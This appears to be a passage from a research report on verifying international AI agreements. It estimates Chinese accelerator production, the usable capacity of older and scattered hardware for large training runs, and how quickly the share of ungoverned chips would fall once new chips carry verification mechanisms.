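Whether a chip counts as non-compliant or ungoverned depends on which rule applies and who is verifying. Huawei's chips, for example, are ungoverned only for verifiers outside China. If the United States and China each required chips to have a location-reporting mechanism certified by its own agency, a new Huawei chip could comply with the Chinese rule but not the American one, and a new NVIDIA chip could do the reverse.

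American law already treats Huawei's chips as non-compliant, though for reasons unrelated to governance mechanisms. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) says that US export controls effectively blacklist the use of Chinese AI hardware anywhere in the world, so companies that adopt it risk American sanctions. The chips are legal in China, where the government urges companies to buy them.

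On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door security risks in the H20, NVIDIA's slowed-down chip for China. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking and location features in exported chips, and claims that NVIDIA already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster then said the H20 was unsafe.

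These objections are to features that a foreign company or government would control, so they don't show whether Beijing would accept a mechanism of its own design or one that both sides had examined. They do suggest that American chips with mandatory trackers would sell badly in China and that buyers there would have another reason to prefer Huawei. In the short run that would add few ungoverned chips, because Huawei already sells about as many as it can make.

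No Chinese accelerator maker is known to have offered to build in a mechanism that reports to an outside verifier. Epoch AI describes Huawei's roadmap as being about faster chips, more memory, larger linked systems and better software. In 2024, Huawei researchers published Ascend-CC, a design for protecting customers' data and models on the company's Ascend accelerators. The design includes a form of attestation. A Chinese regulator could build on a feature like that, but a foreign inspector would have little reason to trust it.

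### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish its output, so outsiders estimate it from analysts' reports, supply-chain data and leaks. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) combines several such estimates for two chips. The Ascend 910B has about a third of an H100's speed, and the 910C, which joins two 910B dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, has about 80%. For 2026, Epoch AI adds a newer chip, the Ascend 950.

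| Year | Chips | H100e | 90% range (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 450,000 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 |
| 2025 | 800,000 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | not given |

Epoch AI's 2026 total consists of 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the 910C. Both versions of the 950 use the same processor, rated at about half an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so they contribute about 540,000 H100e. The 910Cs contribute about 345,000, which brings the sum to roughly the published figure. By this measure the 950 is slower than the older 910C because its dies are smaller. But the 910C cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so a developer who trained in that format might get more performance from a 950.

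Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei's output in 2026 would be just under 4% of NVIDIA's. It gives no range, but says the share would be at most 6%, or about 1.4 million H100 equivalents if NVIDIA ships the expected 23 million.

Other estimates for the same years vary widely. For 2024, You and colleagues cite reports ranging from 200,000 to 450,000 910Bs, while Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, count 507,000 Ascend chips of all kinds. For 2025, the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, which You and colleagues suggest may include only chips made entirely within China, without foreign dies or memory. The bank Mizuho forecast 700,000, according to TechNode (2025), and NVIDIA told the US government to expect 1 million, according to The Wire China.

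The mix of chip models can affect total computing capacity more than the number of chips does. Patel and colleagues put 2025 output at 805,000 chips, including 653,000 of the faster 910C. The research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000, split evenly between the two models. Bernstein's total is close to theirs, which is only 15% higher, but at the speeds above theirs equals about 570,000 H100e, over 40% more than Bernstein's roughly 400,000. You and colleagues chose a mix close to that of Patel and colleagues, whose analysis was more detailed.

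Epoch AI has only a yearly estimate of Huawei's sales, so its quarterly figures assume that sales were constant through the year. Its figure for the fourth quarter of 2025, about 132,000 H100e, is one-fourth of the 530,000 estimated for the year. Since output was growing, the true figure may have been higher.

Huawei produced about 710,000 H100e of chips in 2024 and 2025 combined, close to the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

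### Other Chinese makers

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the sales of China's other accelerator makers, partly from company reports. Some of its figures stop in June 2025, so the smaller companies have probably sold more since then.

| Maker | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
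| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | 0.15 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1.2 million | 204,000 | 0.17 |

These nine companies have sold nearly as many chips as Huawei did in 2024 and 2025, but each of their chips has about the peak speed of a good gaming card. Their chips make up less than a quarter of ChinaTalk's total for Chinese-made accelerators, which is 904,000 H100e with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

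A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of the article, put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the speech meant 16-bit operations, that equals 1.6 million H100e, which is roughly consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for all the AI chips inside China, including foreign ones.

Cambricon has the most ambitious plans of the smaller makers. Tom's Hardware reports a target of 500,000 chips in 2026. At the average speed of its past chips, that would be about 130,000 H100e, or more if the new models are faster. Tom's Hardware doubts that the factories and memory suppliers can support such an increase.

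### Dies from Taiwan

Much of this output was not fully Chinese. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, allegedly produced many Ascend dies for shell companies acting for Huawei. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut dies) through one such company, Sophgo. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which cites government officials' estimate of more than 2 million dies. Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. According to Blablová and Rahman, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and said it had obeyed the law.

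A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two. The Ascends of 2024 and 2025 therefore contained about 1.9 million dies by You and colleagues' count, fewer than either estimate of what TSMC supplied. Even allowing for dies lost in packaging, the foreign supply could have covered most of Huawei's production in those years, so the record up to 2025 is poor evidence of how many chips China can make by itself. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up these dies by about the middle of 2026.

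The episode also matters for any plan to monitor chips at the factory. The United States already restricted what TSMC could make for Huawei, and TSMC knew what it was making, but the customer's identity was apparently false.

### What limits output

The capacity of China's advanced factories, the share of dies that work, and the supply of fast memory could each limit its production of accelerators.

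SMIC owns China's main advanced chip factory but cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It uses older machines and repeats the printing step several times to get fine detail. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at about half the transistor density of TSMC's best process until at least 2030. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC's capacity could still grow from 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, not counting factories that Huawei is building for itself.

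The working share, called the yield, depends heavily on the size of the die. If defects are scattered evenly over a wafer, the chance that a die has none is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives an example based on a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters. If 70% of those chips work, D is about 0.26, and a die of 800 square millimeters made on the same line would work only 12% of the time. The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimeters each and the 950's about 400. The same formula gives yields of 18% and 35%, so cutting the die size by 40% would double the yield and also fit more dies on each wafer. These are illustrations, not measurements. Mizuho put the 910C's yield at around 30%, according to TechNode, while Blablová and Rahman cite reports that SMIC's yields at this level of technology are below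 50%, against 90% for TSMC.

Even at a 35% yield, the supply of dies probably would not limit Huawei. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of the 950's size, so about 50 would work. With 20,000 wafers a month, a third of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity, Huawei could make about 12 million working dies a year, enough for 6 million 950s. That is four times Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascend chips in 2026.

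The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor and supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. Three foreign companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) lead the market, and the United States announced restrictions on sales to China on 2 December 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung delivered 7 million stacks to China in the month before the rules took full effect, and that China had acquired 13 million in all. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

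Chinese-made HBM is only beginning to replace foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They concluded that without more foreign memory, Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends that year. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million, but half of those are the 950PR, which probably uses slower, cheaper memory that CXMT can already make in quantity. Only about 750,000 of the chips use HBM, most of it from the stockpile or smugglers, and about 240,000 use HBM made in China. The prediction was nearly right for chips that use HBM, but it did not account for the 950PR.

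The 950PR's memory is half as fast as the 910C's. Huawei designed the chip to process users' prompts, which is one stage of running a finished model, and it would probably be less useful for training than its H100e rating suggests.

Other Chinese chip makers need the same HBM as Huawei, so some of their growth would displace Huawei's production. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Adding every company's targets together would therefore overstate the national total.

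### Plans for 2027 and forecasts beyond

Huawei now plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late in the year, followed by the 960PR in the third quarter, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Each generation should roughly double the speed of the last, which would make a 960 about equal to an H100. If Huawei made 1.5 million chips again in 2027, all of them 960s, its output would be about 1.5 million H100e. The actual figure will probably be lower, because Huawei will still be selling 950s and its stockpile of foreign memory will be gone.

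Analysts who expect China's output to stay small usually cite memory as the constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, around 1% of what NVIDIA will make. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of NVIDIA's output. This is about right if the increase starts from the chips that use Chinese-made HBM, which amount to roughly 120,000 H100e in 2026. It can't be true of Huawei's total output, because a hundred times the 2025 total would be 53 million H100e, more than twice what NVIDIA is expected to ship in 2026.

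The case for rapid growth is based on factory capacity. NVIDIA's report to the US government predicted that SMIC would make several million 910Bs a year by 2027. NVIDIA was lobbying to sell its own chips in China at the time, so it had a commercial reason to present Huawei as a strong rival. And 3 million 910Bs would equal only about 1 million H100e. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, about 4 million H100e, if memory were not a limit. On this view, output could rise quickly once CXMT solves its problems with HBM or smugglers find a new source of it.

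Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make about 11 million H100e in 2028 if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers could provide. That HBM would be worth over $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible. If China's memory industry expanded far faster than analysts expect, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. For comparison, NVIDIA had sold 13 million H100e in total by the end of 2025.

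These forecasts come from a debate about whether China can compete with the United States, so they compare Huawei's output with NVIDIA's. A verifier needs to know how Huawei's output compares with the size of a prohibited training run, and 1% of NVIDIA's output in 2028 could still be enough for several such runs.

### Output compared with a training run

The table shows how long Huawei would take to make enough chips for a whole training run, assuming, as before, a 90-day run in 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization. The last column includes only chips with Chinese-made HBM.

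| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Total 2026 output | Chips with Chinese HBM only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 370 | 4 hours | 1 day |
| 10^25 | 3,700 | 1.5 days | 11 days |
| 10^26 | 37,000 | 15 days | 4 months |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 186,000 | 11 weeks | 18 months |
| 10^27 | 370,000 | 5 months | 3 years |
| 1.3 × 10^27 (Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026) | 483,000 | 7 months | 4 years |

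Huawei's chips would probably achieve lower utilization than NVIDIA's, because the software is less mature. At half the utilization, all the times in the table would double. Even then, Huawei would need only three days to make enough hardware for a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A frontier run would take most of a year's production, if not more, and Huawei's customers would notice the missing chips.

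Customers have already claimed much of the supply. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models rather than train them, according to TechNode (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* reports that Huawei says it has also shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, so some of its chips may end up in countries that join an agreement even if China does not.

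A state that wanted to train a model in secret could divert an existing data center instead of waiting for new chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, held Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs equivalent to 81,000 H100s in the autumn of 2026. At 35% utilization, it could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about four days and one the size of Grok 4's in about seven months. Epoch AI projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would shorten the Grok 4-sized run to four months.

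## How much of this hardware is usable for a large training run?

The totals so far count peak speed. The 35% utilization in the Grok 4 example already allows for losses common to all clusters, but old, slow or scattered hardware loses more. The best-documented run on scattered gaming cards got 63% as much training per unit of peak speed as a single H100 cluster would, but it was about 16,000 times smaller than Grok 4's.

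### Memory per chip

Older data-center chips have more memory relative to their speed than newer ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and memory speed have each taken more than three years to double. The larger version of the A100 has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed. A fleet with enough A100s to do the arithmetic of a large run would therefore have more than enough memory for it.

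Gaming cards are harder to use because a large model has to be split among more of them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which each machine holds only four to six of a model's 32 layers and passes its results to the machine with the next layers. Even so, the network admitted only cards with at least 24 GB of memory, which rules out most gaming cards. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a two-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 16 separate 48 GB GPUs, with each machine training only some of the experts. Both models are less than a hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model.

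### Link speed

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 million bits per second. If machines on home connections shared their gradients at every step, as chips in a data center do, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take about 5,000 years to train.

Machines can get around this by merging their results less often, training separately for dozens or hundreds of steps in between. They can also compress what they send, for example by sending only the largest changes and rounding them heavily. Both methods tend to make each operation less useful. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that dividing a run among eight groups of chips has the same effect as cutting its computation by a factor of 1.5. At that rate, the Grok 4 example would need 279,000 H100s instead of 186,000 if spread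 over eight poorly connected sites. Extrapolating the same trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of six.

The penalty for a few large groups may be smaller than that. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a Google paper, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found that eight separate groups produced models about as good as a single cluster did. Their largest model had nine billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

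Slow network links are mainly a problem for training runs that pool hardware from many separate owners. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies, which split a run among their own data centers, from communities that train over the internet. A large company can pay for dedicated fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. A state that owned several hidden data centers might be able to connect them just as well, in which case the communities' runs would understate what it could do.

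### Waiting for slower chips, and failures

In ordinary training, all the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next. If a cluster had equal numbers of H100s and A100s and gave each chip the same amount of work, the H100s would be idle about two thirds of the time, and the cluster would run at 48% of its combined speed. Giving the A100s less work avoids most of this loss, but the developer has to balance the work well and keep adjusting it.

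Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on eight groups of Google TPUs that ran at different speeds, four on each of two chip models. The slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. When the groups waited for one another, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Merging results without waiting raised this to 100%, but the model was noticeably worse, especially on tasks involving images. A short grace period for late results restored most of the quality without any idle time.

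A mixed fleet also has to keep training through breakdowns. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions from all causes, not only faulty GPUs, or about one every three hours. Douillard and colleagues simulated much larger fleets, assuming each chip fails once a year on average. The table shows the share of time the chips would spend on useful work.

| How the run handles a failure | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
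| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything stops and restarts | 72% | 38% | 27% |
| The remaining chips regroup and continue | 88% | 69% | 58% |
| Eight independent groups | 98% | 94% | 88% |

The example run would need about 590,000 A100s, so using older chips would move a developer toward the middle column. But the simulation assumes a failure rate about six times Meta's, which was about one interruption per chip every six years. Old chips may fail more often than Meta's new ones did, but probably not six times as often, so the real losses would probably be smaller than the simulated ones.

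### Number formats and software

H100e counts 8-bit integer and floating-point operations equally. An A100 supports only the integer operations, but 8-bit training needs floating-point ones. Its specifications imply about 0.32 H100e, but in an 8-bit training run it would have to use 16-bit arithmetic and would do only 0.16 of an H100's work. The V100 also lacks BF16, the 16-bit format now common in training. These two generations are such a small part of the stock that the correction hardly changes the total. It matters more for Huawei's 910C, which has the same limitation as the A100. Differences in format also distort estimates of GPU progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues say that one popular estimate is nearly double their own because it compares old chips in 16-bit with new ones in 4-bit.

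Standard training software assumes a fixed set of identical chips. According to Avraham and colleagues, if one machine drops out, the others stall and the whole job eventually aborts. Their company, Pluralis Research, had to write a new system to avoid this. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of training on scattered devices, concludes that most such systems solve only one of the problems involved. Little published evidence exists on mixing chips from different companies, and Pluralis used only NVIDIA GPUs while Google used only TPUs.

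### What published runs have achieved

The table lists four training runs over the internet. For Covenant-72B and Consilience, the computation is six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Computation (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | not given | 2.9 × 10^23 |
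| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | about 100 GPUs at a time, mostly gaming and workstation cards | 3.1 × 10^22 |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with eight B200s (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues 2026, *Covenant-72B*). They alternated between training separately for 20 minutes and exchanging results for about 70 seconds. The paper reports a compute utilization of 94.5%, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, but this is only the share of time that the chips were not waiting for the network. At the reported batch size, each group did about 4.2 × 10^15 useful operations per second, roughly a fifth of the peak speed of eight B200s. That is well below the 35% assumed for the Grok 4 example, and little of the gap comes from the internet links.

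The run used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4's and about half the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. On standard tests, Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Clark (2026) judged in the newsletter *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

Computation doesn't guarantee a good model, however. Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and it scored 24%, about the same as random guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the Consilience training run as proof that training over the internet works at a large scale, and says Nous would now concentrate on performance.

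Pluralis-8B is the best test of gaming cards. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, volunteers connected 330 machines, with about 60 active at any time. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55% of them, and the rest were workstation cards and one data-center model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. Avraham and colleagues measured a utilization of 24% across the network, or 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. Much of the loss came from the volunteers' machines, which reached about 20%, compared with 36% to 39% for those Pluralis ran. The typical volunteer machine waited for data half as long as it computed, and fast cards with slow connections waited longer than they computed.

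The whole network had a peak 16-bit speed equal to only about 40 H100s. At the speed it achieved, it would have taken about three and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Pluralis provided every machine that held the model's first and last layers, so the result doesn't show that volunteers could train the model on their own.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many separate machines than pretraining, because the machines that generate answers can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Over 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run that used reinforcement learning to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating answers took four times as much computing power as training on them, according to Epoch AI. Slow hardware could therefore contribute more to a run that relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

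### How far could it scale?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the computation used in training runs distributed over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the methods for training over the internet would probably work at frontier scale, but doubts that the networks running them will have enough chips this decade.

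Two comparisons suggest how much computing power internet training networks could gather. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and a similar investment in AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These comparisons imply that the largest internet training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger than they are now.

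Even the lower estimate is large enough to matter for a treaty. If the sixfold penalty for 10,000 groups applied, a network with Folding@home's speed would do the equivalent of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is several times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, although a public project like this would be easy to find.

Epoch AI may be too optimistic about the methods. It acknowledges that many of them have not been tested at scale or in combination. Pluralis found a practical limit at only 16 machines. The last stage of its network was the slowest, but the company did not add machines there because more copies of those layers would have drifted apart and slowed the model's learning. Neither of the large runs published in 2026 exceeded the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI gave for earlier runs, so twentyfold growth may not be continuing.

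But slow links hinder larger models less. When a model's layers are divided among machines, doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the machines exchange but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. And Epoch AI's doubts about finding chips apply only to voluntary networks, since a state could use chips it already owned.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a treaty to make scattered training more attractive, because cheaters would want to avoid large sites. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. They also favor limiting how much data can enter or leave a small cluster, so that it could send text to users but not gradients to other clusters. The limit would have to be very tight, because the groups that trained Covenant-72B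 compressed their updates more than 146-fold, so each sent only about 2 GB every 20 minutes.

### Power

Using older chips would also raise a hidden run's electricity use. The table compares four generations of NVIDIA data-center chips for the Grok 4 example, using NVIDIA's figures for peak speed and maximum power. The last column doubles the power to allow for servers and cooling, though newer buildings may need less.

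| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Watts per chip | Watts per trillion FLOP/s | Chips needed | Megawatts, chips only | Megawatts, whole site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 300 | 2.4 | 1,470,000 | 440 | 880 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 400 | 1.3 | 589,000 | 236 | 470 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 700 | 0.7 | 186,000 | 130 | 260 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,500 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 73,000 | 88 | 180 |

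Using A100s instead of B200s would add about $50 million in electricity costs over 90 days at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would hardly deter a state. Detection is the larger risk for the cheater, but at this scale even the B200 fleet would be conspicuous. It would draw 180 megawatts, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, however, an A100 fleet would draw about 9 megawatts and a B200 fleet about 4, so the extra power used by old chips would give a verifier little help if the limit were that low.

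### Discount factors

A chip's discount factor is the share of its H100e rating that it would contribute to a run like the Grok 4 example, compared with H100s in a single cluster. The ranges below are estimates based on the evidence above.

The usable fraction of data-center accelerators ranges from about 0.5 to 1. The high end is for recent chips in one well-built cluster. The low end comes from dividing by 1.5 for training across eight sites, then multiplying by the 84% that Google measured with mixed chips and by 88% for failures. This low end is pessimistic, because training in separate groups also reduces the losses from waiting and failures.

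For gaming cards, the high end is 0.63, which Pluralis achieved with a small model. Dividing by six, the factor for 10,000 groups, gives a low end of 0.1. Server CPUs with matrix units reach about 14% of their peak speed, compared with 35% for H100s, so their high end is 0.4. Dividing by six again gives a low end of 0.07. The CPU range is the least reliable because nobody has published a large training run on CPUs.

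There are no published utilization figures for Chinese chips in large runs either. The high end assumes that they match NVIDIA's utilization, and the low end assumes that their software halves it and that the run is spread over eight sites.

In the low cases, all the gaming cards together could not complete the Grok 4 example in 90 days, and neither could all the server CPUs. But the low figure for gaming cards, 0.08 million H100e, would be enough for about 20 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

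| Hardware | Capacity on paper (million H100e) | Discount factor | Usable capacity (million H100e) | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-center accelerators | about 40 | 0.5–1 | 20–40 | Google's tests with up to nine billion parameters; simulated failures |
| Gaming cards | 0.8–10.3 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.08–6.2 | One run with 8.6 billion parameters; extrapolation to 10,000 groups |
| Server CPUs | 2.5–11.6 | 0.07–0.4 | 0.2–4.6 | Speed tests on single chips; no large runs |
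| Chinese accelerators, 2024–2026 (partly included in the first row) | about 1.8 | 0.3–1 | 0.5–1.8 | Assumed software losses; no published measurements |

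## How fast does the ungoverned share of the world's AI hardware fall?

If every new AI accelerator carried a trusted mechanism from some date on, and the world's stock kept growing at recent rates, the ungoverned share would fall below 20% within two years. The amount of ungoverned hardware would barely change in that time, because adding governed chips doesn't remove the old ones.

### If every new chip is governed

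Suppose the world has S H100e of accelerators on the cutover date, when all newly made accelerators must start to carry mechanisms. The stock multiplies by G each year, and for now assume that owners never retire a chip. After t years the total stock is S × G^t. The ungoverned part is still S, so its share is

S / (S × G^t) = G^(−t).

S cancels out, so the share depends only on how fast the stock grows and how much time has passed since the cutover.

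Epoch AI found that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2019 and the end of 2024. Growth then sped up, and the stock of all companies' chips tripled during 2025. The newest figures are lower. Quarterly sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

When sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. On the 2.5-fold trend, sales would be about 10 million H100e in the last quarter of 2026 and 29 million in the whole year. The stock would rise from 20 million to about 49 million, also a 2.5-fold increase.

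| Annual growth of the stock (G) | Basis | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until the share is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | an assumed slowdown | 67% | 44% | 30% | 5.7 |
| 2.3 | NVIDIA's chips, 2019–2024 | 43% | 19% | 8% | 2.8 |
| 2.5 | all chip sales since 2024 | 40% | 16% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 3.3 | slightly faster than in 2025 | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1.9 |

The three faster rates come from years when developers were competing to build larger clusters. A treaty that banned large training runs would probably reduce demand for new chips, although demand for running finished models might keep sales up. If sales stayed at the 2026 level of 29 million H100e a year, the ungoverned share would be 63% after one year, 46% after two and 36% after three. If manufacturing stopped, the share would stay at 100% until owners scrapped the old chips or inspectors added mechanisms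 to them. A verifier can therefore rely less on new chips to shrink the ungoverned share under a stricter treaty.

The formula also assumes that all new chips change over on the same day, but a rule might apply only to new designs and let manufacturers keep making old ones. In Epoch AI's NVIDIA series, the total for Ampere chips rose by almost a fifth between late 2022 and spring 2023, as their successor, Hopper, was arriving. If half of the capacity sold in the first year after the cutover lacked mechanisms, the ungoverned share at 2.5-fold growth would be 70% after one year and 28% after two. This has about the same effect as postponing the cutover by seven months.

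### Chips that the rule leaves out

Some new chips will probably stay outside any rule. Let u be the exempt share, the fraction of new capacity that manufacturers still make without mechanisms after the cutover. The new capacity after t years is S × (G^t − 1), and a fraction u of it is ungoverned. Adding the legacy stock S and dividing by the total gives

ungoverned share = u + (1 − u) × G^(−t).

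The second term shrinks toward zero as the stock grows, but the first stays constant, so the share never falls below u.

| Exempt share of new capacity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40% | 16% | 6% | 1% |
| 3.5% | 42% | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 55% | 37% | 30% | 26% |
| 75% | 85% | 79% | 77% | 75% |

These figures assume 2.5-fold growth. An exempt share of 3.5% roughly matches Chinese chip makers' share of world output in 2026, about 1 million of 29 million H100e. If their chips were exempt, they would add only a few percentage points to the ungoverned share for the first three years. After that, they would make up most of the ungoverned share, unless Chinese chip makers' share of world output had fallen by then.

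The 25% row represents a verifier who doesn't trust a company to certify chips it designs for itself. Google's TPUs alone made up about a quarter of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2026, if Epoch AI's estimate of 2 million H100e is right and total sales were about 8 million.

Exemptions also make the amount of ungoverned hardware grow. With a 3.5% exempt share, it would rise from 49 million H100e at the cutover to about 74 million three years later, even as its share of the world's AI hardware fell to 10%.

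This model excludes graphics cards and server CPUs, which on paper add between 3 and 22 million H100e to the ungoverned total. If accelerator sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock of accelerators would pass 700 million H100e by the end of 2029, and today's cards and CPUs would be at most 3% of the total.

### Share and amount

NVIDIA's change from Ampere to Hopper chips shows how old chips lose share. In Epoch AI's series, Ampere chips provided 86% of the computing power of NVIDIA's chips in the first quarter of 2023 and 21% in the last quarter of 2024, even though their total computing power fell only about 2%, from 8.4 × 10^20 to 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

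| Quarter | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Ampere's total speed (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2023 | 11% | 86% | 3% | 8.4 × 10^20 |
| Q4 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% | 8.8 × 10^20 |
| Q2 2024 | 3% | 38% | 59% | 8.9 × 10^20 |
| Q4 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% | 8.2 × 10^20 |

NVIDIA's customers were already making this change without any rule by buying Hopper chips, which can attest, unlike the older ones. In seven quarters, the share that could attest rose from 3% to 77% while the total grew fourfold. The formula predicts that Volta and Ampere's share would fall from 97% to 24%, and Epoch AI's figure is 23%. The match is close because hardly any old chips left service in the series. Epoch AI estimated these totals rather than counting chips, so the small rises and falls in Ampere's total may be noise.

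Ampere's 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s equals the 16-bit speed of about 830,000 H100s. That is over four times what the Grok 4 example needs, even though Ampere had dropped to a fifth of NVIDIA's total. Volta lasted even longer, as its total fell by about a quarter during 2023, six years after its release, and then held steady through 2024. According to Epoch AI, a generation typically drops below half of the total about four years after release.

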